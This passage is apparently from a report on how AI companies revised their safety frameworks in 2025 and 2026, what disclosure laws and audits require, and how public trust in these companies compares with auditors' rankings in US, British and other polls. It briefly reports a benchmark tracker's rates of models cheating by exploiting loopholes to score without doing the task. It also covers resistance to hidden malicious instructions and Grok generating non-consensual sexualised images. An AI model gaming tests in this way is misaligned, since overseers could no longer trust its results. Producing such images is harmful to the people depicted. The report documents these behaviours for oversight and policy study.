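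Across all 24 risks, how often companies mentioned a risk had no clear relation to how severe a panel of 272 experts thought it was. None of the 100 companies acknowledged the danger of companies racing each other at the expense of safety, which the panel had placed among the five most severe risks. Among the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, 85% acknowledged discrimination and 15% acknowledged misalignment, which is AI acting against the goals of its designers or users.

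A company that does not disclose a risk may still be managing it. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, slightly more than the 68 that named such a risk. The sample included only companies listed on stock markets in December 2025, so it left out several privately held developers of the most capable systems.

### Policy changes in 2025 and 2026

Scores and counts describe a single point in time. Finding out when a policy changed, and in which direction, requires comparing the old text with the new. *Silent Revision* (2026) does this for 12 revisions of safety frameworks. It traces 306 material changes to existing commitments, of which 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Revisions repeatedly removed the numbers attached to thresholds. Where companies had given some account of what was new, those accounts left out 70% of the weakenings and 52%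 of the strengthenings, so readers who relied on them would have got too favourable a picture.

The 75% figure excludes the 173 entirely new commitments that the revisions added. If those count as changes too, the weakening share drops to 230 out of 479, or 48%. But a new commitment to publish something may not make up for weakening an earlier commitment to stop.

The table below lists the main changes at five companies, including two failures to publish on time or at all. A revision is "mixed" if it both added and removed protection and neither clearly outweighed the other.

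| Date | Company | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | New Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do | Weaker |
| April 2025 | Meta | Llama 4 comes out without a technical report | Weaker |
| Spring 2025 | Google | Model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 arrive late | Weaker |
| September 2025 | Google | Version 3.0 of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework adds manipulation and misalignment, while the pause commitments of earlier versions fade | Mixed |
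| December 2025 | xAI | Short revision of the August framework, with four material changes | Mixed |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy drops the promise to pause unilaterally and adds 26 commitments | Weaker |
| 2026 | Meta | Revised framework adds 57 commitments, and 46% of the changes to existing ones weaken them | Mixed |
| By September 2026 | Google | Version 3.1 of DeepMind's framework, in which 38% of the changes to existing commitments weaken them | Stronger |

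Auditors would dispute several of these labels. *Silent Revision* classifies most of Anthropic's changes as weakenings, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers condemned the retreat but raised the company's grade. They judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its pause commitments, and its grade fell, although most of the changes in version 3.1 are not weakenings. They gave Meta a better grade for a more detailed document but criticized it for backsliding on its own pause commitment. xAI's grade also fell, although weakenings are not a majority of the changes in its December revision. That revision made only four changes, too few to show much either way.

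These disputes are mostly about how much weight each commitment should get. A count treats a promise to halt development as one item among dozens, equal to a promise to update a document every year. Someone who cares chiefly about whether a company would stop in an emergency would do better to look for that one clause than at the totals. A member of the public who remembers only that clause, and loses trust when the company removes it, arguably understands the framework better than someone who counts commitments.

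There is also disagreement about clauses that refer to competitors. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) noted that Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by what rivals have already released. The defence is that if a comparably dangerous model is already on the market, holding back a second one prevents little extra harm. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers answered that such clauses invite a race to the bottom, because each company can cite another as its excuse. The defence is strongest for risks that one released model already creates in full, and much weaker when each further developer adds a new chance of an accident or a theft.

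Outsiders may not be able to tell why a company changed its policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes updates at xAI and Google DeepMind that made commitments less specific or weaker without clear justification. It also acknowledges that the original commitments may have been badly calibrated, or that practice inside the company may have stayed the same or improved while the public document shrank. A public log of changes and the reasons for them would help outsiders tell these cases apart.

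### What the law makes companies publish

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publicly justify material changes to their safety frameworks. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, described it as the first law to require developers of the most advanced AI to disclose safety information. The risk summaries that accompany new models must state how much outside evaluators were involved. Companies may redact passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

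However, the law does not require companies to list every clause they change. A company can justify a revision in general terms and leave readers to find out which threshold is no longer numerical.

The EU AI Act requires more disclosure to officials than to the public. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training, but their technical documentation goes to regulators on request and, in part, to businesses that build on the models. In certain cases, people must be told that they are dealing with an AI system. Companies that sign the Act's code of practice also promise to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, a condition that is open to interpretation. Saeri and colleagues point out that the Act does not require companies to report publicly on the AI risks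 they face or create.

Compulsory disclosure may change companies' behaviour more than pledges do. Saeri and colleagues cite research on British listed companies, which cut their greenhouse-gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made them report emissions in their annual reports. However, emissions have a standard unit that lets investors easily compare firms, and nobody has yet found one for the risk of losing control of a model.

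### Paper, conduct and the case for outside auditing

A company can score well on any of the audits described so far without doing what its documents say. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Its reviewers found that whistleblowing policies at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match how the companies had treated dissenters. Conversely, a company with good safeguards but a small publishing budget will look careless.

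One remedy is to test what the models do. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported the first results. The tracker measures how often models cheat by exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. But two other Google models came first on resistance to hidden malicious instructions. A single grade for Google would hide such differences, as would a survey question about trust in Google. Tests of models, however, cannot show whether a company has secured its weights or would halt a dangerous project.

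In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publishing more cannot by itself produce well-calibrated trust, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose that independent auditors get secure access to non-public records, systems and staff, check the companies' claims, and publish conclusions others can rely on, as financial auditors do. They define four levels of assurance for these audits. The first corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet.

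Homewood and colleagues discuss a more limited audit, which checks whether a company follows its own framework. Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to such reviews by the spring of 2025. A company can make this kind of review easier to pass by weakening its framework, so a separate review would be needed to assess whether the framework is good enough.

Auditing also has risks. Reviewers see secrets, and some will leak or misuse them. Homewood and colleagues mention an insider at Amazon Web Services who found a misconfiguration during a security review and later exploited it to reach banking data at Capital One. An inaccurate review could create a false sense of security. An auditor paid by the company has a reason to be lenient, so Brundage and colleagues want mandatory disclosure of financial ties and urgent work on other ways to fund audits. They also warn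 that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their systems. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds.

An audit's effect on public trust depends largely on how much of the result is made public. In the least demanding version that Homewood and colleagues describe, a company announces only that a review took place, which would give people a reason to trust the company without telling them whether it had passed. Under the White House accord of September 2026, auditors' reports go to a committee of each company's own board.

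## Single surveys: what the public knows and whom it trusts

An audit can affect trust in a company only among people who have heard of it. In March 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, more than half of American voters did not recognise its name. Voters are much more likely to have an opinion of the AI industry as a whole, and it is usually negative.

### Who has heard of the companies

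Caltech researchers Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) asked 2,187 registered voters which technology companies on a list they had heard of (*What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*). YouGov ran the survey online from 13 to 20 March. At least 92% had heard of each of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Fewer had heard of OpenAI (74%), the chipmaker Nvidia (54%), Anthropic (47%), the Chinese developer DeepSeek (42%) and xAI (15%). Only 1.8% claimed to know Moros, an invented company on the list, so few people were ticking names carelessly. Anthropic's 47% may have been higher than usual because its dispute with the US Defense Department had recently made headlines.

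People recognise products more readily than the companies that make them. Verasight, another American pollster, listed both in its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), for which it interviewed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June.

| Company | Had heard of it, company name only (Caltech, March) | Had heard of it, with product name (Verasight, June) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 74% | 90% ("ChatGPT") |
| Anthropic | 47% | 51% ("Claude") |
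| xAI | 15% | 51% ("Grok", with Elon Musk's name) |
| DeepSeek | 42% | 31% (same name) |

The two surveys also covered different populations, registered voters for Caltech and all adults for Verasight, and were three months apart. DeepSeek, whose name was the same in both lists, scored 11 points lower in June, so gaps of that size may have nothing to do with wording. The 36-point gap for xAI is too big for those differences to explain. Someone who knows Grok but not xAI could read that xAI had weakened its safety framework without realizing that the company makes Grok.

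Awareness also varies by education, party, gender and age. According to Alvarez and colleagues, voters with a postgraduate degree were 26 points more likely to have heard of Anthropic than voters with a high-school education or less. Democrats were 20 points more likely to have heard of it than Republicans, and men about 12 points more likely than women. Voters aged 18 to 30 knew OpenAI and DeepSeek better than voters over 65 did, but the older group knew the big technology companies better.

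People can recognise a company's name without having a view of it. The polling company Morning Consult tracks thousands of brands every day and asks Americans whether they trust each one "to do the right thing". In March and April 2026, 73% answered "don't know" or "no opinion" about Anthropic, compared with 80% for xAI, 47% for Google's Gemini and 44% for OpenAI (Laughlin 2026, *The AI Trust Report*). Only 17% said they trusted Anthropic, so even if the new policy had led one in ten of them to stop trusting it, the drop of 1.7 percentage points would have been too small for a typical poll to detect.

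Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) found the same in open-ended interviews, which recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults between 23 March and 3 April. The interviewers named six AI companies, along with products most people might recognise, and asked whether respondents had strong feelings about any of them. Most had little to say because they did not know enough to tell the companies apart. Another question described how Grok had created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, many without their consent, as well as thousands of children. Outrage was the most common reaction, but 13% of respondents mentioned that they had not heard of the incident, and others may have been unaware of it without saying so.

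### Motives and candour

Americans' opinion of the industry is easier to measure, since they do not need to tell one company from another. Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, interviewed 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February 2026. According to The Next Web, 59% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop AI responsibly. The interviews ended the day before Anthropic published its rewrite, so the responses were not a reaction to it.

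People credit AI companies with ability more often than with honesty. On 6 May Morning Consult asked 1,048 adults whether they agreed with statements about American AI companies. Thirty per cent agreed that the companies were helping to advance medical and scientific research, and 24% that they were innovative and their technology impressive. Only 13% agreed that they were upfront about the limitations and potential risks of their products, 13% that they were sincerely interested in limiting harm, and 12% that their leaders were generally credible and trustworthy.

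Most of the other 87% did not say that AI companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks, since only 33% of respondents agreed when Morning Consult offered that statement. Similarly, 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% accepted neither statement about the leaders. Some of those people may have a mixed opinion, and many probably have none.

In June, Verasight asked adults about the regulations that AI companies had proposed. Only 9% thought the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. Another 15% saw both motives as equal, and 33% were unsure. Those who chose self-interest were almost two-thirds of the people who gave a view, but less than half of all adults. The wording may have influenced the result, because the self-interest option described a particular strategy,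 shaping the rules to favour established companies and block competition. Respondents who had never thought about the question might have found that explanation plausible when they saw it.

Trust in the companies' leaders is no higher. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (2026) reports that 33% of American adults had confidence in tech leaders in a November survey, the latest of these surveys, which was lower than for the other groups Pew asked about. Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) describes a CNBC poll that asked Americans aged 18 to 34 about seven chief executives, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. More than two-thirds of respondents distrusted each of them to expand the use of AI responsibly. These answers partly reflect how people feel about the individuals.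 Slingshot Strategies found that opinions of Grok had less to do with the product than with what people already thought of Elon Musk.

Anthropic's survey is by far the largest. Anthropic (2026) paid YouGov to interview 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025, and found that 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The company has an obvious interest in the subject, but the result is unfavorable to it. The question is about who should have power, not whether a company is honest, so someone could believe that Anthropic will keep its word and still not want it to decide how society uses AI.

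Whether trust looks positive or negative can depend on the question. When Morning Consult asked in May whom people trusted to use AI responsibly, AI companies had a net trust of −14, but average net trust in the leading AI brands was about +8 in March and April. On average, 58% of respondents had no opinion on the brand question, and people who trust a familiar product to "do the right thing" may not have been thinking of AI safety.

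### Whom people would trust instead

Anthropic's respondents were most likely to trust independent experts to make decisions about AI, but fewer than half (43%) did. 20% trusted international bodies, 20% the federal government, and 19% state and local governments. However, "independent experts" is an appealing label that doesn't refer to a particular institution with a record people could hold against it.

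RAND, a research organisation, had asked 2,000 American adults a similar question in March and April 2025 (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). It first asked how important it was that a responsible entity monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated this 6 or higher and 48% rated it 10. RAND then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and none of the above.

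More respondents chose "none of the above" than any other answer. Among those who chose a specific arrangement, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, ahead of private firms and the US government. Sargent and colleagues treated "none of the above" as no opinion, but it could equally mean that a respondent distrusted every option. The question also combined two roles, operating an AI system and overseeing it, although an operator is not well placed to oversee its own system independently.

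Sargent and colleagues also estimated how the answers varied with people's other views, income, age and sex. For each extra point of importance a person gave to monitoring, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were about 23% higher, and the odds of choosing private firms were about 9% lower. Someone who rated monitoring at 10 therefore had nearly three times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership as a similar person who rated it at 5. Among otherwise similar people, men's odds of choosing private firms were about two and a half times women's.

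Support for publishing safety information is much broader. In Verasight's survey, 89% supported requiring AI companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. The same share supported requiring independent evaluators to review those systems before release, and 81% would let the federal government block a system it found to pose a risk. Anthropic has proposed all three measures in some form. Yet only 9% think companies propose rules mainly to protect people, so approval of a policy evidently does not carry over to the company that proposes it.

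The 89% figures probably overstate how settled opinion is. Verasight offered only four answers to these questions, from strong support to strong opposition, with no option for people who were unsure. When the same respondents could say they were unsure about the companies' motives, a third did. Verasight also did not ask whether people knew that California already requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their test results, so some of the 89% may have been asking for something that already exists.

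Stating a cost also reduces support. In fathomai's *AI Governance*, a newsletter post about American polling, 83% supported slowing the development of human-level AI until people understand the risks better. Respondents split roughly in half when told that countries would coordinate the slowdown, and support fell further when they were told that the United States would give up some control. Asked to choose between sharing decisions and leaving them to companies, respondents favoured sharing by 53% to 35%.

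The Next Web reported that 67% of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, a larger share than doubted the companies. Yet Verasight found that 49% would give the government the final say in safety disputes with AI companies, while 15% would give it to the companies and 35% were unsure. Verasight asked this right after a question about one particular dispute, however. People seem to prefer government regulation to companies regulating themselves, even though they doubt the government can do it well. Gallup also found majority support for testing by independent experts, which may be popular because it avoids this choice.

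### The public's ranking and the auditors'

People could have little trust in the industry as a whole and still have a good sense of which companies are safer. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index ranks companies on safety, and that ranking can be compared with the public's. Morning Consult asked about six of the companies in the index, using the name of an AI product for Google and Meta. The last column of the table below leaves out everyone who had no opinion.

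| Company (name in the survey) | Auditors' order | Trust | Distrust | Net trust | Trust among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 17% | 9% | +8 | 65% |
| OpenAI | 2 | 32% | 23% | +9 | 58% |
| Google (Gemini) | 3 | 38% | 15% | +23 | 72% |
| Meta (Meta AI) | 4 | 38% | 30% | +8 | 56% |
| xAI | 5 | about 9% | 11% | about −2 | about 45% |
| DeepSeek | 6 | 16% | 16% | 0 | 50% |

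Of the 15 possible pairs among the six companies, the public's net trust ranks ten in the same order as the auditors and four in the opposite order, with one tie. The public and the auditors both put xAI and DeepSeek at the bottom, but the public reverses the auditors' top three. The auditors rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google third, whereas in net trust Google is well ahead and Anthropic is one point behind OpenAI, a gap too small to be meaningful.

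Among people who have an opinion, 12 of the 15 pairs match. Google stays first, and Anthropic moves up to second because its low net trust in the full sample mostly reflects how few people have a view of it. Even the agreement at the bottom may have little to do with safety, since people may distrust DeepSeek because it is Chinese or xAI because of Musk.

A survey that asked directly about responsibility also put Google first, though narrowly. The polling firm co/efficient interviewed 1,566 registered voters by text message and landline from 2 to 4 May. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports that 10% named Google as the company they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 31% named one of the seven other companies listed, and 59% said none of them or were unsure. In the same survey, 54% named Google as the company they trusted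 most for online search, so voters were willing to name a company when they knew the product well.

Familiarity is a plausible reason for Google's lead. Nearly every voter has heard of Google, and many have used its search engine for years. A person who doesn't know how Google and Anthropic test their models may reasonably rely on that experience, much as Downs's voters relied on party ideology. In the co/efficient survey, the older consumer companies, Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, had an average net favourability of +20 points, while Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI ranged from −20 to −42. Apple and Amazon have good reputations mostly because of phones and shopping, which are weak evidence of whether either company would contain a dangerous AI model.

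Product use cannot fully explain the differences in trust. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 44% of adults used ChatGPT and 24% used Gemini, yet Gemini has the higher net trust. Meta is better known than OpenAI or Anthropic, but it has the highest distrust of the six. Being known gives people grounds for an opinion, good or bad, and Google's long record of useful products has apparently helped it more than Facebook's record has helped Meta.

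Some of Google's lead also comes from the survey's choice of names. Morning Consult asked about "Gemini", a product, but about "OpenAI" and "Anthropic", which are companies. When it asked Americans about ChatGPT, net trust was +18, twice OpenAI's figure and five points behind Gemini's. People may like a tool without thinking much about the company behind it. For a study of safety claims, the relevant measure is trust in the company, because the company writes the policy.

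People who know Anthropic may rate it much higher. Axios (2026) reported a ranking of the reputations of America's 100 most visible companies in which Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th, the same order in which the auditors put them. The Harris Poll, which produced the ranking, surveyed 18,523 Americans between 13 February and 3 March and first asked which of the companies they were familiar with. This removes people who would otherwise answer at random, but it also limits each company's ratings to people who know it. Anthropic is best known among Democrats and the highly educated, so the rest of the public might not rate it as highly if they came to know it.

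The co/efficient result points the other way. The voters it surveyed in early May viewed Anthropic unfavourably by at least 20 points, shortly after Morning Consult measured net trust at +8 among all adults. The conflict is hard to resolve because the samples, the questions and the ways of contacting people all differed. A gap of 28 points or more between surveys a few weeks apart is far larger than any plausible effect of a change in one company's safety policy, so comparing one pollster's results from before a change with another's from afterwards would be nearly useless.

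### Britain and other countries

British opinion of AI companies is also mostly negative. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported in October that 59% of Britons had an unfavourable view of them. That rose to 76% among people who never use AI, while 41% of daily users had a favourable view. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular than AI companies.

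Use and approval go together, but YouGov's figures cannot show which causes which. Using AI may reassure people, or those who already trust the companies may be more willing to use it. Claude had the highest satisfaction score among current and former users of AI assistants in data that YouGov collected in Britain from March to July 2026, according to TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT*. It scored 56.2, ahead of Gemini with 46.5 and ChatGPT with 46.0. The auditors also rank Anthropic first, but satisfied users may simply like how well Claude writes or codes.

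Morning Consult measured net trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries, with data collected up to April 2026. Net trust ranged from +3 in Canada to +80 in Nigeria, and was +11 in Britain, +18 in the United States, +22 in Germany and +73 in India. OpenAI has the same Preparedness Framework for all of these countries, so the framework cannot explain the 77-point range. People in different countries may also use survey scales differently, which would make some gaps look bigger or smaller than they are.

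Laughlin describes distrust as almost entirely concentrated in the English-speaking developed world. The figures only partly support this, because Sweden and the Netherlands scored slightly below Britain, and Russia scored below the United States. But people in only six of the other 27 countries trusted ChatGPT less than Americans did, so the American surveys are a poor guide to the level of trust elsewhere.

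Australians are among the most sceptical of AI companies. In a privacy survey by the country's information commissioner, 4% considered AI companies trustworthy, according to Information Age's *Australians may love genAI, but we don't trust it*. In a separate survey of 17,310 Australians, OpenAI was the 19th most distrusted brand, although about 10.5 million people in the country use ChatGPT. Many evidently use the product without trusting its maker. Their distrust may lead to complaints or votes for regulation, but it has not yet driven many customers away from OpenAI.

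High trust does not prove that the public is well informed either. *Trust in tech companies dropped globally* (Jones, 2026) reports on the yearly international trust survey run by the public-relations firm Edelman. Trust in technology companies was about 30 percentage points lower in the United States than in China, and the gap was larger for AI companies. Jones attributed the high Chinese figure to tight control of information and limited press freedom. If that is right, low trust in America may partly reflect people's freedom to read bad news about the companies.

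### Well-founded distrust and ignorance

When a single survey finds low trust in AI companies, there are two very different possible explanations. People may know that companies have dropped pledges and published reports late, and have adjusted their expectations. Or they may know nothing about the policies and distrust the companies because they distrust big business or fear losing their jobs. Either could produce Anthropic's 15% or Morning Consult's 12%. The audits gave no company more than 2.66 out of 4.3 in July, which suggests that low trust is fair. But they don't show which explanation is right, because people can reach a fair verdict without knowing about the policies.

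The reasons people give for distrust tend to be concerns that safety frameworks barely address. Morning Consult's respondents most often agreed that AI companies' products had spread misinformation (39%) and threatened jobs (38%), while 20% saw a real risk that AI would end human civilisation. When co/efficient asked voters how AI could help or harm them, 34% mentioned job losses and 32% misinformation. Distrust on those grounds may be reasonable, but a company could strengthen its whole catastrophic-risk framework without addressing it.

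Better-informed groups don't all seem to lean the same way on trust. In Caltech's survey, men and voters with more education were more aware of AI companies. According to Morning Consult, both groups also trusted AI brands more, with net trust of +18 among college graduates against +8 among other adults, and +16 among men against +9 among women. But Democrats and young people, who were also more aware of companies such as OpenAI, trusted the brands less. Net trust was +11 among Democrats and +19 among Republicans, and Gen Z's +4 was the lowest of any generation. These are group averages, so the Democrats who had heard of Anthropic might not be the ones who distrusted it.

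IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* argues that trust depends on more than knowledge, because most people cannot assess safety claims about machine learning and instead judge whether the institutions behind a technology seem to manage it responsibly. The article's example is genetically modified food, which 37% of Americans thought was safe in 2014, compared with about 88% of scientists in one survey. Comparing public and expert opinion is harder for AI companies, because experts disagree about the risks and much of the evidence about the companies' conduct is secret.

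Asking people only whether they trust a company doesn't show whether those who distrust it know what it has done. A pollster could first ask people whether they think Anthropic still promises to pause development unilaterally, then whether they trust the company, and finally why. If people who knew Anthropic had dropped the pledge trusted it less than similar people who didn't, that would be some evidence of informed distrust. But the news might have reduced their trust, or they might have followed it because they were already suspicious.

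## Repeated surveys: how trust has moved since 2025

Americans' trust in AI brands rose for most of 2025 and then started to fall. The best evidence is Morning Consult's brand tracking, because the company asks the same question every day and collects between 700 and 5,000 answers a month about each brand. Laughlin averaged net trust across ten AI brands: Gemini, Perplexity, DeepSeek, Meta AI, Character.AI, Microsoft Copilot, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Apple Intelligence. The average rose from 6.2 points in January 2025 to about 12 in October 2025, then fell to 8.5 in April 2026.

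Laughlin also broke down net trust by age, income and party for March and April 2026. Those tables give 11.7 for all respondents, and he does not explain why this is higher than the trend line. On the trend line, net trust grew by little more than a third from its January 2025 level of 6.2, but comparing that level with 11.7 would suggest that it had nearly doubled. The tables are useful for comparing groups, but only the trend line shows change over time.

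Annual polling could have missed most of this movement. Trust in the ten brands fell by an average of 1.4 points between April 2025 and April 2026, which implies an average of about 9.9 in April 2025. Polls in those two months alone would have shown this small decline but not the rise of about 2 points and the later fall of 3.6.

The dates of the companies' policy changes do not match this pattern well. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI loosened its framework, and Google and Meta published technical reports late or not at all, but average trust rose until October. Perhaps the news took half a year to reach most people, and trust then fell in response. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause promise cannot have started the fall, because the company announced the decision four months after the peak. It could not have added much to the fall either, because even a 20-point drop in Anthropic's net trust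 would have lowered the average of ten brands by only 2 points.

### Which companies gained and lost

Changes in trust in individual companies are a better test of whether trust follows policy, since the companies revised their policies at different times. The table shows each company's change in net trust from April 2025 to April 2026 beside its main policy changes that year.

| Company (name in the survey) | Change in net trust (points) | Policy changes | Does the direction fit? |
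|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini) | +6.0 | Late reports on Gemini 2.5; mixed revision of the framework in September 2025 | No |
| Anthropic | +1.4 | Promise to pause unilaterally dropped in February 2026 | No |
| OpenAI | −2.2 | Requirements made adjustable to competitors' conduct in April 2025 | Yes |
| Meta (Meta AI) | −5.0 | Llama 4 released without a technical report in April 2025 | Yes |
| xAI | −5.5 | Short, mixed revision of the framework in December 2025 | Unclear |

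Two companies fit, two do not and one is unclear, which is about what chance would produce. The two that fit, OpenAI and Meta, are also weak cases because they made their changes in the same month as the first measurement, so some people may already have reacted by then.

Chance alone could account for the smaller changes. Laughlin gives only a range for the sample sizes, so the margins of error here are rough. If Morning Consult had 5,000 simple random interviews in each of the two months, the margin for a change in net trust would be about 2 points for Anthropic and 3 for OpenAI, and neither company's change exceeds its margin. Even with only 700 interviews a month, the margin for xAI would be just under 5 points, so its fall is probably real. Gemini's gain would be within the margin at 700 interviews and well outside it at 5,000, but Gemini was the only brand whose trust rose consistently,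 so its gain is probably not due to chance either.

Anthropic's small gain could have several explanations. Most people had no opinion of the company, and many had never heard of it. Its dispute with the Defense Department was also in the news around the time of the policy rewrite, and may have raised trust in the company as much as the rewrite lowered it. Two measurements a year apart cannot separate these effects.

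Changes in public trust match the auditors' scores slightly better than they match the list of policy changes. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 announcement that the top performers in its index had widened their lead over the rest. The top three, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gained an average of 1.7 points of net trust over the year, while Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, which scored much lower on the index, lost an average of 4. Even without Gemini, the leaders lost only 0.4 points on average. People may be noticing broad differences in how responsibly the companies behave without following their policies.

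Six companies are too few to settle this, and other explanations also fit. Perplexity, an AI search company that the institute does not grade, lost 5.4 points, almost as many as xAI. Gemini may have gained because more people started using it. According to the University of South Carolina, which runs an AI opinion tracker, Gemini use "jumped to 60%" by December 2025, while ChatGPT use stood at 82%. These are presumably shares of AI users, because Pew found in February that only 24% of all adults used Gemini. Either way, Gemini reached many new people in the same year that trust in it rose.

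### Yearly and occasional polls

Bentley University and Gallup ask Americans every spring whether they trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In 2023, 21% of the 5,458 people surveyed trusted businesses "a lot" or "some", according to Bentley University's *Business in Society Report*. That share reached 31% in May 2025, when Gallup (2025) surveyed 3,007 adults. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports that it was 27% a year later, based on 3,270 interviews. With samples of this size, chance could account for a difference of a little over 2 points, so the 4-point fall is probably real.

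The question covers every business that uses AI, including banks and shops, so the answers are only indirect evidence about developers. The fall may come from a lower opinion of business in general, rather than from views about AI. Over the same year, the share of Americans who said that businesses have a positive effect on people's lives also fell by 4 points, from 65% to 61%, after four years of gains.

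The drop was much larger among adults under 30. The share with at least some trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with none at all rose from 29% to 41%. A general decline in the reputation of business could explain this only if that reputation fell especially sharply among the young.

Quinnipiac University, which polls by telephone with live interviewers, has asked about AI developers more directly but less often, in polls published in April 2025, March 2026 and September 2026. For the March poll, it interviewed 1,397 adults from the 19th to the 23rd, with a margin of error of 3.3 points (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The table's figures come from the side-by-side results in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

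| Share of American adults who said that | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| the people or organisations leading AI development do not represent their interests | 37% | 47% |
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily life | 44% | 55% |
| AI will reduce the number of job opportunities | 56% | 70% |
| the government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% |
| businesses are not transparent enough about their use of AI | 73% | 76% |
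| they can trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time | 22% | 21% |

If the two polls were about equally precise, a difference below roughly 5 points could be chance. The top three rows show clear changes and the bottom two do not. People's trust in what AI tells them stayed flat while their opinion of its developers got worse, so a poll that measures only trust in "AI" may miss a change in how people see the companies.

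The question about interests is the closest of the six to trust in developers. In both polls, only 5% said that the people leading AI development represented their interests. The share who said they didn't know enough to judge fell from 54% to 46%, which accounts for most of the 10-point rise in negative answers. Quinnipiac interviewed different people each time, so the polls can't show how individuals changed their answers, but the simplest reading is that most people who made up their minds during the year decided that the developers didn't represent their interests.

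The share who want more regulation rose 5 points. Wlezien's thermostatic model would predict a rise if the public had noticed companies loosening their rules, but growing worry about jobs could also explain it. The rise is barely larger than chance alone could produce.

By autumn the figures had levelled off. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a change of 2 points since March. The release came four weeks after OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed the company's critical threshold for cyberattack ability, but a question about daily life is poorly suited to detecting a reaction to that. The poll also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The March release has no such figure, so this result is a baseline for later polls.

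The Reuters/Ipsos monthly polls began too recently to show anything about 2025.

### A question without a trend

The question that comes closest to testing belief in safety claims has only one published result. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, a non-profit research group, asked American adults whether they trusted the companies behind large language models, with OpenAI as the example, to put safety ahead of profits, and 23% said yes (Sentience Institute, 2023). *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) gives an average score of 3.19 on a scale where "no" counts as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7. This implies that about half of the 1,099 respondents said no and about a quarter were unsure.

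Repeating this question would be valuable because it is about a promise that almost every safety framework implies. But the institute asked it in a supplement that *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) described as "one-time". The institute ran its regular survey again in November and December 2024, but the published comparison of results does not include the question. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the institute fielded another supplement in 2025, but it gives no figure for trust in AI's creators.

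Any later figure would also have to come from the same kind of sample. In the 2024 wave, the institute surveyed its usual nationally representative panels and also 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, found statistically significant differences on 82% of the items. For example, 66% of the representative sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 57% on Prolific. Switching from one source to the other between waves would therefore have produced an apparent 9-point shift even if opinion had not changed.

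### Use, jobs and scandals

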